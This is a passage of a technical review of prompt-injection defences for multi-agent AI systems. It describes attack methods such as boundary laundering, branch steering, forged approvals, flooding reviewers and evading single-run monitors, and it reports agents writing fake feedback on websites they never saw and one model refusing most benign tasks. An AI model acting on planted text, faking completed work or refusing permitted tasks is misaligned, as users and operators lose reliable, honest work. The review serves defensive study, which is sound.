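| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
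| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. In one, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites, which contained a planted instruction to send a link to someone else. The orchestrator's program pasted the text of one page into its instruction to the Slack agent, which sent the link.

The protection made the systems less useful. This table shows the share of the 97 tasks they completed when nobody was attacking.

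| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% when unprotected and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL.

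Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the performance loss from multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models. That is fair relative to agents that already use CaMeL, but compared with no protection, GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points and GPT-4.1's fell by more than two thirds. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's performance by 8 points and Claude Fable 5's by about 20.

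Most failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can respond to an unexpected result by calling another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner anticipated that result. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the difference.

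A system may also appear to complete a task without doing the work it required. When multi-CaMeL handled the request for website feedback, the orchestrator's planner had no access to the websites, so it wrote the feedback in advance, praising one site's "clean design and user-friendly interface". The attack failed and the messages were sent, but the feedback wasn't based on the websites.

### Why 0.2% doesn't contradict the theorem

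The theorem is about whether an attack exists, while the 0.2% is the average success rate over 4,745 combinations of tasks, attacks and models, about nine of which succeeded. Boundary laundering works only if the orchestrator puts outside text into another agent's instruction, and most of the benchmark's tasks may give it little reason to.

Suppose 1% of requests lead the orchestrator to do this, and a planted instruction works in 20% of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 0.2% of all requests. But an attacker who knows which requests are vulnerable can plant text in the data those requests use, such as an applicant database that managers often ask to have summarised. That attacker succeeds on 20% of those requests and has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent ones. These numbers are invented. Peters-Gill and colleagues aimed their applicant attack at the boundary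 but don't report its success rate.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed templates that take no account of the defence being tested. When attackers in the paper's tests could observe the results and revise their text, some defences that had done well against the templates failed up to 50% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a larger test of this kind, in which attacks beat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

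GPT-5.5's 0.0% attack success rate without any protection is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), even against the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% succeeded at the largest budget. Multi-CaMeL's 0.0% is stronger evidence because there is also an argument for why the attacks should fail.

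Defences like CaMeL may hold up better against adaptive attackers than defences that rely on a model to recognise malicious text, because ordinary code makes the final decision. There is little direct evidence so far. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules, reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But they tested only one small model and one attack template.

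Yang and colleagues point out that a low success rate also doesn't show whether an attack failed at entry or spread through several agents before something blocked it. Some of the benchmark's attacks on protected agents may have failed simply because the system couldn't finish the task. GPT-4.1, for example, completed only 38% of tasks with CaMeL in each agent, even when nobody was attacking.

### What control-flow integrity still allows

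Control-flow integrity stops an attacker from adding steps to a plan, but not from influencing which of the existing steps the system takes. If the shop used multi-CaMeL, its planner might write a program that issues a refund if the records show a double charge and otherwise sends an apology. A false note in the records could still lead to a refund, because the plan already includes that step.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and many other possibilities. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes closing any cookie notice, so the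 agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) concludes that such agents need limits on data as well as on control flow.

Noninterference would rule out branch steering, because it prevents untrusted data from affecting the system's actions at all. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies a version of noninterference. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The language also lets a programmer mark data as trusted, because an agent that never acted on outside information would be of little use. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

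Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, so it could miss a similar dependence on untrusted data and let that data influence an instruction. The argument for multi-CaMeL's security assumes that the interpreter catches every such dependence, but the current software doesn't.

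Some violations are invisible in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run it offers a colleague Tuesday, and in another, with the same free times, it offers Thursday. Each offer is fine on its own, but if the assistant chose differently because one of the busy periods was a confidential job interview, its choice reveals something about the interview.

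A monitor that examines one run at a time can't catch this without raising false alarms, because each run is permissible by itself. Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as monitors. The models approved the individual actions almost every time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrail systems the team surveyed compares runs. Even a monitor that compares runs would get only statistical evidence about a real agent, because a language model may make different choices at random.

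Multi-CaMeL's guarantee is also limited to trees of agents. It doesn't yet cover agents that write to each other as equals, share a memory or pass messages in a loop. Even an agent that serves two orchestrators would need extra care, because if it kept its conversation history between tasks, untrusted text from one orchestrator's task could reach its planner while it worked for the other.

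## Checks placed at the boundary

Multi-CaMeL protects a handoff by keeping outside text away from the models that plan. A designer can also leave the agents unchanged and have ordinary code check each request passed between them. The code can verify who sent the request, what authority came with it, whether the shop's rules allow the action, and whether the sender should be able to reach the recipient. These checks stop different attacks, so a request can pass three of them and still be fraudulent.

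### One refund request

Suppose a logged-in customer opens a ticket because the shop charged her twice for an $80 order. The shop's website attaches a token, a signed record that allows one refund of up to $80 on that order within two days. Software carries the token from agent to agent, so no model can rewrite it. The agents confirm the double charge as usual, and the orchestrator asks the refund agent to pay.

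The message system delivers this request because the orchestrator is on the refund agent's list of permitted senders. The refund agent's software verifies the orchestrator's signature. The refund tool then checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and unused, and that it names this order. The tool also looks at the card processor's records, finds two charges of $80 and no earlier refund, and refunds one charge to the card.

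The table shows how the same checks would handle five dishonest requests.

| Attack | Permitted sender? | Valid signature? | Valid token? | Allowed by the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised ticket reader messages the refund agent directly | Stopped | | | |
| An intruder sends a request in the orchestrator's name | Passes | Stopped | | |
| A planted instruction makes the orchestrator request a refund on a stranger's order | Passes | Passes | Stopped | |
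| A customer falsely claims a double charge | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| A customer falsely claims that the goods arrived broken | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The shop has no record that contradicts the last customer's claim. To guard against that lie, it needs a person to review the claim, a photograph of the goods, or a limit on how many such claims it accepts from one customer.

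### Who sent the request

An agent's software signs a message by combining it with a secret key. The recipient can then check which key produced the signature and whether the message has changed since. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents a demonstration refund agent that signs everything it writes to the shop's database. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and a routine scan raises an alarm.

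Signatures are useful only if agents have separate identities. Saboo and Dong note that agents usually share one database connection, so nobody can prove which agent wrote a record. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents identities separate from employees' accounts and recording the task and the person behind each action. In Google's ADK repository, the triage agent instead posted through an account that counted as a trusted collaborator.

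A signature doesn't show why an agent sent a message. An orchestrator that follows a planted instruction signs the resulting request with its own valid key. For this reason, Saboo and Dong also enforce the refund limit in code outside the model. Their sample code, a simplified demonstration, accepts a change to an order as long as "149.00" appears somewhere in the database command, so a command could contain that figure and still refund a different amount. A reliable check has to read the amount that the database will record.

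### What authority came with it

The simplest way to let agents act for a user is to give each agent the user's access token. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that every agent can then do everything the user can. Under an existing internet standard, an agent can exchange the token for a narrower one before delegating, but it has to contact the issuing service each time. CAPMAS instead uses macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer, and no holder can remove a restriction.

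*AGENTCAP* (2026) gives exact rules for narrowing. Suppose a token allows action $a$ on resource $r$, for at most $b$ calls, until time $e$, and its holder may delegate it through at most $d$ more handoffs. A token derived from it must satisfy

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

The last condition guarantees that every chain of delegation ends. If the customer's token reaches the orchestrator with $d = 1$, the refund agent's copy has $d' = 0$ and the refund agent can't delegate it further. Before each action, a gateway checks the token, whether anyone has revoked it, and how many calls remain. Rules like these provide the narrowing that *AgentRFC* found no agent protocol enforced.

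*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design that also limits which kinds of data an agent may move and where it may send them. The researchers ran 45 attacks by planting instructions in five office workflows, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code. One small open model attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. The researchers acknowledge that this result was guaranteed because each attack asked for something outside the agent's permissions.

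A more informative test used longer conversations. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the monitor and in nine with it. All nine were code reviews, where the agent's job was to post comments in a place that outsiders could read, so it could reveal a secret without exceeding its authority.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can close that gap. A monitor that doesn't check what messages contain must either allow both a harmless comment and one containing a secret, or block both. The shop has the same problem, because its orchestrator may reply to whoever wrote the ticket. A filter that reads the replies could help, but it would have to distinguish legitimate disclosures from leaks. In one test, a filter that blocked every message containing protected data stopped all the leaks but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish.

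The grant also has to be right. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to it, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor was working correctly.

Tokens can also be stolen, as Drift's customers found. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that ties each token to the agent that received it, so a thief also needs that agent's identity. When they gave a simulated attacker both, the stolen token worked. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. The 8,100 is just the size of the environment they invented. The 1.5 is more useful because it depends on the delegated task and wouldn't grow if the company added more tools. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on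 the same principles.

### Whether the rules allow the action

A policy check decides whether to allow an action by examining the action itself, ignoring any earlier approval. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a check adds to signed tokens. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, then to a validator that approved or rejected it, and then to an executor that could change a database of email records. The supervisor was ordinary code, and the researcher and validator ran on the same 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

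With authorisation on, the executor required a signed, single-use token for the task and then consulted a separate policy. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds. To simulate a compromise, they replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and held the signing key. All the unsafe tasks reached execution without authorisation, and none did with it.

The team then tested the token and the policy separately, using one seed.

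| Protection against an attacker who holds the signing key | Unsafe tasks executed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token made no difference because the attacker could sign a valid one. Signatures should still stop attackers who don't have the key, but Safin and colleagues didn't test that.

The 100% and 0% are less impressive than they look. The validator failed every time because the team had replaced it with a compromised one, so the 100% doesn't measure how easily an attacker could deceive a real validator. The main policy copied the labels that the team used to score the results. A second policy, written without the labels, agreed with them on all 60 tasks, but the same group had written both the tasks and the policy. The experiment shows that the compromised validator couldn't get around the policy check, but not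 how well a policy would handle requests its writers hadn't anticipated, or how other models and architectures would behave.

Such requests can be hard to anticipate. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. A policy that checks only vendors and amounts could let the payment through, even though the agent's task never included committing the company to a new contract.

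### Who may reach whom

Four agents can have 12 one-way links between them, but the shop needs only five: one from the ticket reader to the orchestrator, and one in each direction between the orchestrator and each of the other two specialists. A list of permitted links can block the other seven. At ServiceNow, where the summarising agent found a more powerful agent through automatic discovery, putting the two in separate teams would have blocked that link.

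Such a list needs maintenance because tools change. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data. It recommends keeping a register of approved tools and blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. The list also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted links, as the planted instruction in the applicant database did.

### Four defences on a six-agent system

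In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several defences on a single system of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. An orchestrator directed specialists in retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 types of attack, each with 50 different texts, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

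The baseline relied only on instructions telling the agents to reject unauthorised requests. The four added defences were:

- signed messages with a record of which agents had contributed to them;
- filters on everything that entered or left an agent;
- tool access limited by role, enforced outside the model;
- a monitor that looked for unusual patterns of communication.

The next table groups the attacks by where they entered. Its last column is an average of the four categories, weighted by the number of attack types in each.

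| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Communication monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
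| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report 4.2% for the combination, not 3.2%, and don't explain how they calculated it. Filters helped most overall, followed by signed messages, the monitor and role limits. The separate reductions add up to about 38 percentage points, more than the attackers' original success rate, so the defences must have stopped many of the same attacks.

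Two of the results are puzzling. The filters inspected messages between agents as well as tool outputs, but had no effect on attacks through those messages. Signing stopped most of these attacks, including ones in which a compromised agent put instructions in its own output. Paul and Nandy say this is because injected instructions can't forge a signature. But Safin and colleagues found that a compromised agent that still has its key doesn't need to forge one. The record of contributors may have prevented more of these attacks than the signature did.

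The results come from one system running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since replaced. For each attack, Paul and Nandy report the highest success rate among the three. They refined the attack texts to get past the baseline's instructions, then used the same texts against the added defences without adapting them. Adaptive attacks like those in *The Attacker Moves Second* would probably succeed more often.

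The defences may also rank differently in other systems. In the shop, for example, most attacks would enter through tickets, and a limit in the refund tool might matter more than any filter.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test that requires no tokens or detailed policies. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
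- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and the user's inbox could be allowed to write only to trusted recipients.

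The shop can pass or fail this test depending on how its designers count.

| | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive access | C: changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Yes | No | Yes, opens tickets |
| Records agent | No | Yes | Yes, adds notes |
| Refund agent | No | Yes | Yes, pays refunds |
| Orchestrator | Only if the ticket reader's summaries count | Yes | Yes, replies to customers |
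| Whole route | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the designers treat messages from their own agents as trustworthy, all four agents pass Meta's rule. Yet a stranger's instruction can still reach the orchestrator through a summary, and the orchestrator has both B and C. Although Meta states the rule for a single agent, its stated aim is to keep an attack from completing the chain from A to B to C. That reasoning applies equally when the chain runs through several agents.

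The rule is much stricter when applied to whole routes, and most useful multi-agent systems would then need supervision somewhere. A designer can avoid that need by ensuring that one handoff can't carry an attacker's instructions, for example by limiting the ticket reader's output to an order number and a reason code. The orchestrator could still receive a false claim, which Meta's rule isn't designed to prevent.

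Sessions create a similar loophole. Meta allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, which removes any planted text it has read. But in the new session, the agent can still read a stranger's claim if the records agent saved it earlier, so the designers would have to treat account notes as untrustworthy input too.

### Human approval

A person can stop an action that every automatic rule allows, such as the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, but only if they know what they are approving. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers what the action would change and where any data would go, not just the name of a familiar tool. Approval also has to come early enough, because refusing to let an agent send an email doesn't undo its earlier reading of private records, and the data may get out another way.

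Reviewers who see many harmless requests can stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, two of them fraudulent. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes more than eight hours, and someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above $150, and this leaves 40 a day, the reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each, but fraudsters can avoid review by asking for $149.

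Attackers can also cause fatigue deliberately. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, includes flooding human reviewers in a list of threats reproduced in Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026). Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

An attacker may instead forge the evidence the reviewer relies on. The attack on Google's ADK repository would have shown the maintainer an approving review from an automation account. In the shop, the orchestrator might present a customer's false claim to the reviewer as a confirmed double charge. The reviewer needs to see the card processor's records as well as the agents' account of them. The approval should cover only the exact order and amount on the reviewer's screen, so nobody can reuse it for another refund.

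Forged approvals can do harm even when they fail. Safin and colleagues planted one in a document that the researcher retrieved. It didn't get the validator to approve any unsafe tasks, even without the other protections, but it made the validator so cautious that it rejected about half of the safe ones. An attacker could have used this to disrupt the system.

The team then added another model call, which removed claims of earlier approval before the validator saw them. This reduced wrongful rejections from 49% to 7%. With the forgery gone, however, the validator approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, and the policy check had to stop them. This forgery was obvious, so a subtler one might be harder to remove.

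### Revoking access and cleaning memory

Some attacks will get through, and responders then need to both end the affected agent's task and revoke its token. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token working at another service, while revoking a token may not stop work already under way.

Revocation also has to reach every token derived from the original. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by cancelling an orchestrator's task and then having one of its workers continue. In all five cases, a fixed list of permitted destinations let the worker act, but their monitor stopped it by checking that every earlier grant in the chain was still valid. Expiry dates help when responders miss a token. Single-use tokens prevent an attack described in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, in which an attacker resends an old delegation message to restore access that its sender has lost.

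Shared memory is harder to repair. Suppose the shop discovers on Friday that a ticket from Monday planted a false note in a customer's account, saying that the customer never has to return goods. The shop would have to:

1. Stop any tasks that began with the ticket and are still running.
2. Revoke the ticket's token and every token derived from it.
3. Find everything the agents wrote after reading the note, including summaries and notes on other accounts.
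4. Remove the false material and rebuild the affected records from reliable sources.
5. Review the refunds paid since Monday.

Step 3 is practical only if the system recorded where each piece of information came from. Deleting the original note wouldn't remove a summary that repeats it. If the records are incomplete, the shop may have to discard everything its agents have saved since Monday, including accurate notes. It may never recover money it has already paid out.

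Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment. They add that a system hasn't recovered until someone verifies that the property it was supposed to protect holds again. For example, the shop could repeat recent refund decisions with the cleaned records and check whether any change.

### What OWASP and the protocols require

OWASP's (2025) voluntary guidance lists ten main risks for agentic applications, including abuse of identity and privilege, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that the list also covers attackers who exploit people's trust to get unsafe approvals.

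The recommended remedies include most of the checks above. According to SC Media, OWASP advises strict allowlists, cryptographic proof of identity and a quick way to revoke compromised tools or connections. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* recommends keeping memory stores separate, filtering what goes into them, tracking where entries came from and letting suspicious ones expire.

OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had taken over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The standard defines points where agent platforms let outside software inspect and control what an agent does, so that a company can enforce the same policies, which it must write itself, on different platforms.

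MCP's rules are more specific but cover less. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the version of its authorisation specification dated July 28, 2026. The specification provides for short-lived tokens, and each token must name the server it is for, so a thief can't use it at another server. The server validates the token without relying on the model's judgment. But the specification has no mechanism for narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another. A developer who follows it can protect the connection between an agent and a tool but still pass too much authority along a chain of agents.

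Dantuluri and Sundi also examined the default settings of AutoGen, CrewAI and a similar library, LangGraph. None of the three provided any of the eight protections they looked for, which included narrowing, revocation and enforcement outside the model. The libraries are not presented as authorisation systems, so developers have to add these protections themselves, and they have no settled standard to follow. OpenAI's guide cites a proposed internet standard for agent authentication and authorisation, but notes that it was still an individual draft in August 2026.

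## Whether dividing a system makes it safer

A designer could avoid most of these boundary checks by giving one agent every tool, but an attacker who took over that agent would then control every tool. Simple arithmetic shows when dividing the work reduces the expected damage and when it increases it.

### Expected loss

Suppose everything a system can reach is worth 1 in total, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any agent that reads outside text. If one agent can reach everything, the expected loss is 0.05.

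If five agents that all read outside text each hold a fifth of the access, and the attacker can't cross from one agent to another, the expected loss is $5 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. The attacker has five ways in, but each yields only a fifth as much, so dividing the access doesn't change the expected loss.

Suppose instead that an attacker who takes over one agent has a 30% chance of crossing to each of the others. For simplicity, assume that the attacker can make only one hop and that all attempts are independent. An agent is safe only if the direct attack on it fails and no attack reaches it from the other four. Each of those has a $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$ chance of reaching it, so a given agent falls with probability

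$$1 - (1 - 0.05)(1 - 0.015)^4 \approx 0.106.$$

This applies to all five agents, so the expected loss is also 0.106, about twice as much as with a single agent.

If only one of the five reads outside text, the attacker has one way in. Success there gains that agent's fifth and, on average, 30% of the rest:

$$0.05 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3) = 0.022.$$

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything |
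|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five agents, all exposed, no crossing | 5% | 22.6% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Five agents, all exposed, 30% crossing | 10.6% | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| Five agents, one exposed, 30% crossing | 2.2% | 5% | 0.04% |

The last three systems have the same number of agents, but their expected losses differ by a factor of almost five. The difference comes from how many agents an outsider can reach and how easily an attack can cross between them. With two exposed agents, the expected loss is 4.4%, slightly lower than with one agent with everything. With three, it is 6.5%, which is higher than with the single agent.

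Adding agents helps less than strengthening the boundaries between them. With one exposed agent, going from five agents to twenty lowers the expected loss from 2.2% to 1.7%. Keeping five agents and halving the attacker's chance of crossing a boundary lowers it to 1.6%. The loss stays above 1.5% however finely the designer divides the access, unless crossing becomes harder, because the attacker can still expect to get 30% of whatever the exposed agent doesn't hold.

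Division also makes a total loss rarer, even when it raises the average loss. With all five agents exposed and the attacker able to cross between them, the attacker gets everything about once in 200 attacks, compared with once in 20 for a single agent. A company that could survive losing a fifth of its records, but not all of them, might accept a higher average loss to reduce that risk. For a company that any breach would ruin, the chance of any breach (third column) matters more, and it is lower with a single agent than with five exposed ones.

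These figures assume that attacks on each agent succeed or fail independently. If the five agents run on one model and the same text takes over either all of them or none, the attacker gets everything 5% of the time, the same as with one agent.

The 5% figure is realistic for a single attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, but competitors could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. The 30% figure is only an example, because the chance of an attack crossing between agents depends on what they send each other.

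### Separating the reader from the tools

One of the best results for dividing a system comes from *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), by Cheng and Tsao of the security company Trend Micro. They took their attacks from a Microsoft competition in which people planted text in emails to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 attacks, 649 (2.8%) succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

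They then split the agent into a reader, which saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor, which saw only the summary but could send email. They also tested a fixed summary format with separate fields for the sender, subject, contents and actions to take.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks, out of the same 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent with the fixed format | 92 |
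| Reader and actor | 2 |
| Reader and actor with the fixed format | 0 |

In terms of the model above, only one agent was exposed, it held nothing worth stealing, and attacks almost never crossed to the other.

The comparison somewhat overstates how much safer the divided system is. The single agent's score is 100% because Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks that had already beaten it. Its behavior is partly random, so it might have resisted some of them on a second try. Cheng and Tsao didn't run the other 22,250 attacks against the pair, and some of those might have worked. The attacks were also written for a single agent, so nobody had tried to make them work after being summarized.

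Cheng and Tsao argue that the protection holds however convincing an attack is, which is true of the reader because it has no tool for sending email. The actor does have one, and planted content still got into 63.7% of the summaries with the fixed format. The actor ignored it every time, but this depended on the model's behaviour and on how much the summary had weakened the attack. They acknowledge that an attack designed to survive the format could do better.

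Some systems have several agents but little separation between them. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked simulated household robots that shared a controller. The controller put every robot's observations into one model call and got back an action for each. Text planted in one robot's observations also affected its teammates. Giving each robot its own call made attacks less successful but didn't stop them. The tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model, with only five runs per condition.

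### A cheaper reader

The model above assumes that the exposed agent is as hard to fool as the single agent it replaces. But designers often use a cheaper AI model to read large amounts of text, and it may be easier to fool. If one of five agents is exposed, the advantage of dividing the system disappears once that agent's chance of being taken over rises from 5% to about 11%.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how much a cheaper reader can matter. They had two commercial coding agents that can delegate work to other agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, answer 180 questions about a fictional world from a folder of records. They added forged documents that supported the wrong answer, but left the real record in place. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue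 line that every real record had.

In one version, the forgery was a note, supposedly by a senior archivist, saying that earlier readers had misunderstood the record. Another version used five documents, made up of this note, a correction notice and several later sources that repeated the error. The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Cheaper model reads, working alone | Strong model delegates to cheaper one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
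|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did no harm, so the problem was the cheaper reader, not delegation itself. The strong model caught some of the errors. With the five documents, for example, Claude Code made about half as many mistakes as the cheaper model did alone, so a system can be somewhat stronger than its weakest agent.

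The reports' omissions were part of the trouble. When Claude Code's strong model read the five forged documents itself, it detected the missing catalogue line all 180 times. The cheaper model's reports mentioned the missing line only 96 times. The system went wrong in 22% of the cases where the report mentioned it and 64% where it didn't. With the archivist's note, however, whether the report mentioned it made no clear difference.

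In a smaller test of 40 questions, a simple remedy, adding a checker told only that the files might be unreliable, reduced the errors from 15 to 1. Having the reader quote the original record reduced them to 3, but 40 questions are too few to tell which remedy is better.

Wang and Mannby deliberately chose forgeries that a strong model would catch, and required the strong model to delegate. Delegating made less difference when the strong model was already easy to fool. Codex accepted a simple correction notice 172 times when its strong model read the files and 180 times when it delegated. Both products also resisted explicit instructions in planted text. The experiment therefore shows that a cheaper model reading the files can let false information through, but it provides less evidence about whether an attacker could take control of the system's tools.

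### When the attacker is the user

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied a different danger, in which the user asks the system to do something harmful and the main protection is that the model may refuse. They adapted three sets of harmful tasks for multi-agent systems: 100 web browser tasks, such as sending phishing emails; 160 requests for malicious code; and 44 desktop tasks. They also measured how well the systems did harmless tasks.

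The team compared 13 arrangements. One was a single agent with every tool. In three, an orchestrator directed one executor, giving it a loose plan, a detailed plan or one step at a time. In three more, an orchestrator divided the tools among two, three or four specialists. Two had no orchestrator and connected four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four gave the agents in the star and the mesh more memory.

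In each attempt, the system refused while planning, refused after an agent had delegated the work, took some harmful actions without finishing, or completed the harmful task. The table shows how often systems running on GPT-4o completed it.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, loose plan | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
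| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, step by step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

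On browser tasks, an orchestrator with one executor was safer than a single agent, but dividing the tools among specialists roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of harmful tasks completed. The systems with specialists also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks (95–98%, compared with 93% for the single agent), so a designer who tested only ordinary performance would have preferred the more dangerous system.

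For code, every way of dividing the system made it less safe. Systems with specialists also completed 38–48% of the harmless coding tasks, while the single agent completed 58%.

The desktop results are weak evidence. The difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks out of 44, and GPT-4o completed only one of the 50 harmless desktop tasks when working alone and none in any divided system. GPT-5.4 working alone completed 42% of the harmless desktop tasks and 11.4% of the harmful ones. With one executor following a plan, its completion rate on harmful tasks rose to 15.9%. With four specialists, that rate fell to 6.8%, but the system also completed only 22% of the harmless tasks, so the drop may only reflect lower capability.

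#### Why the refusals disappeared

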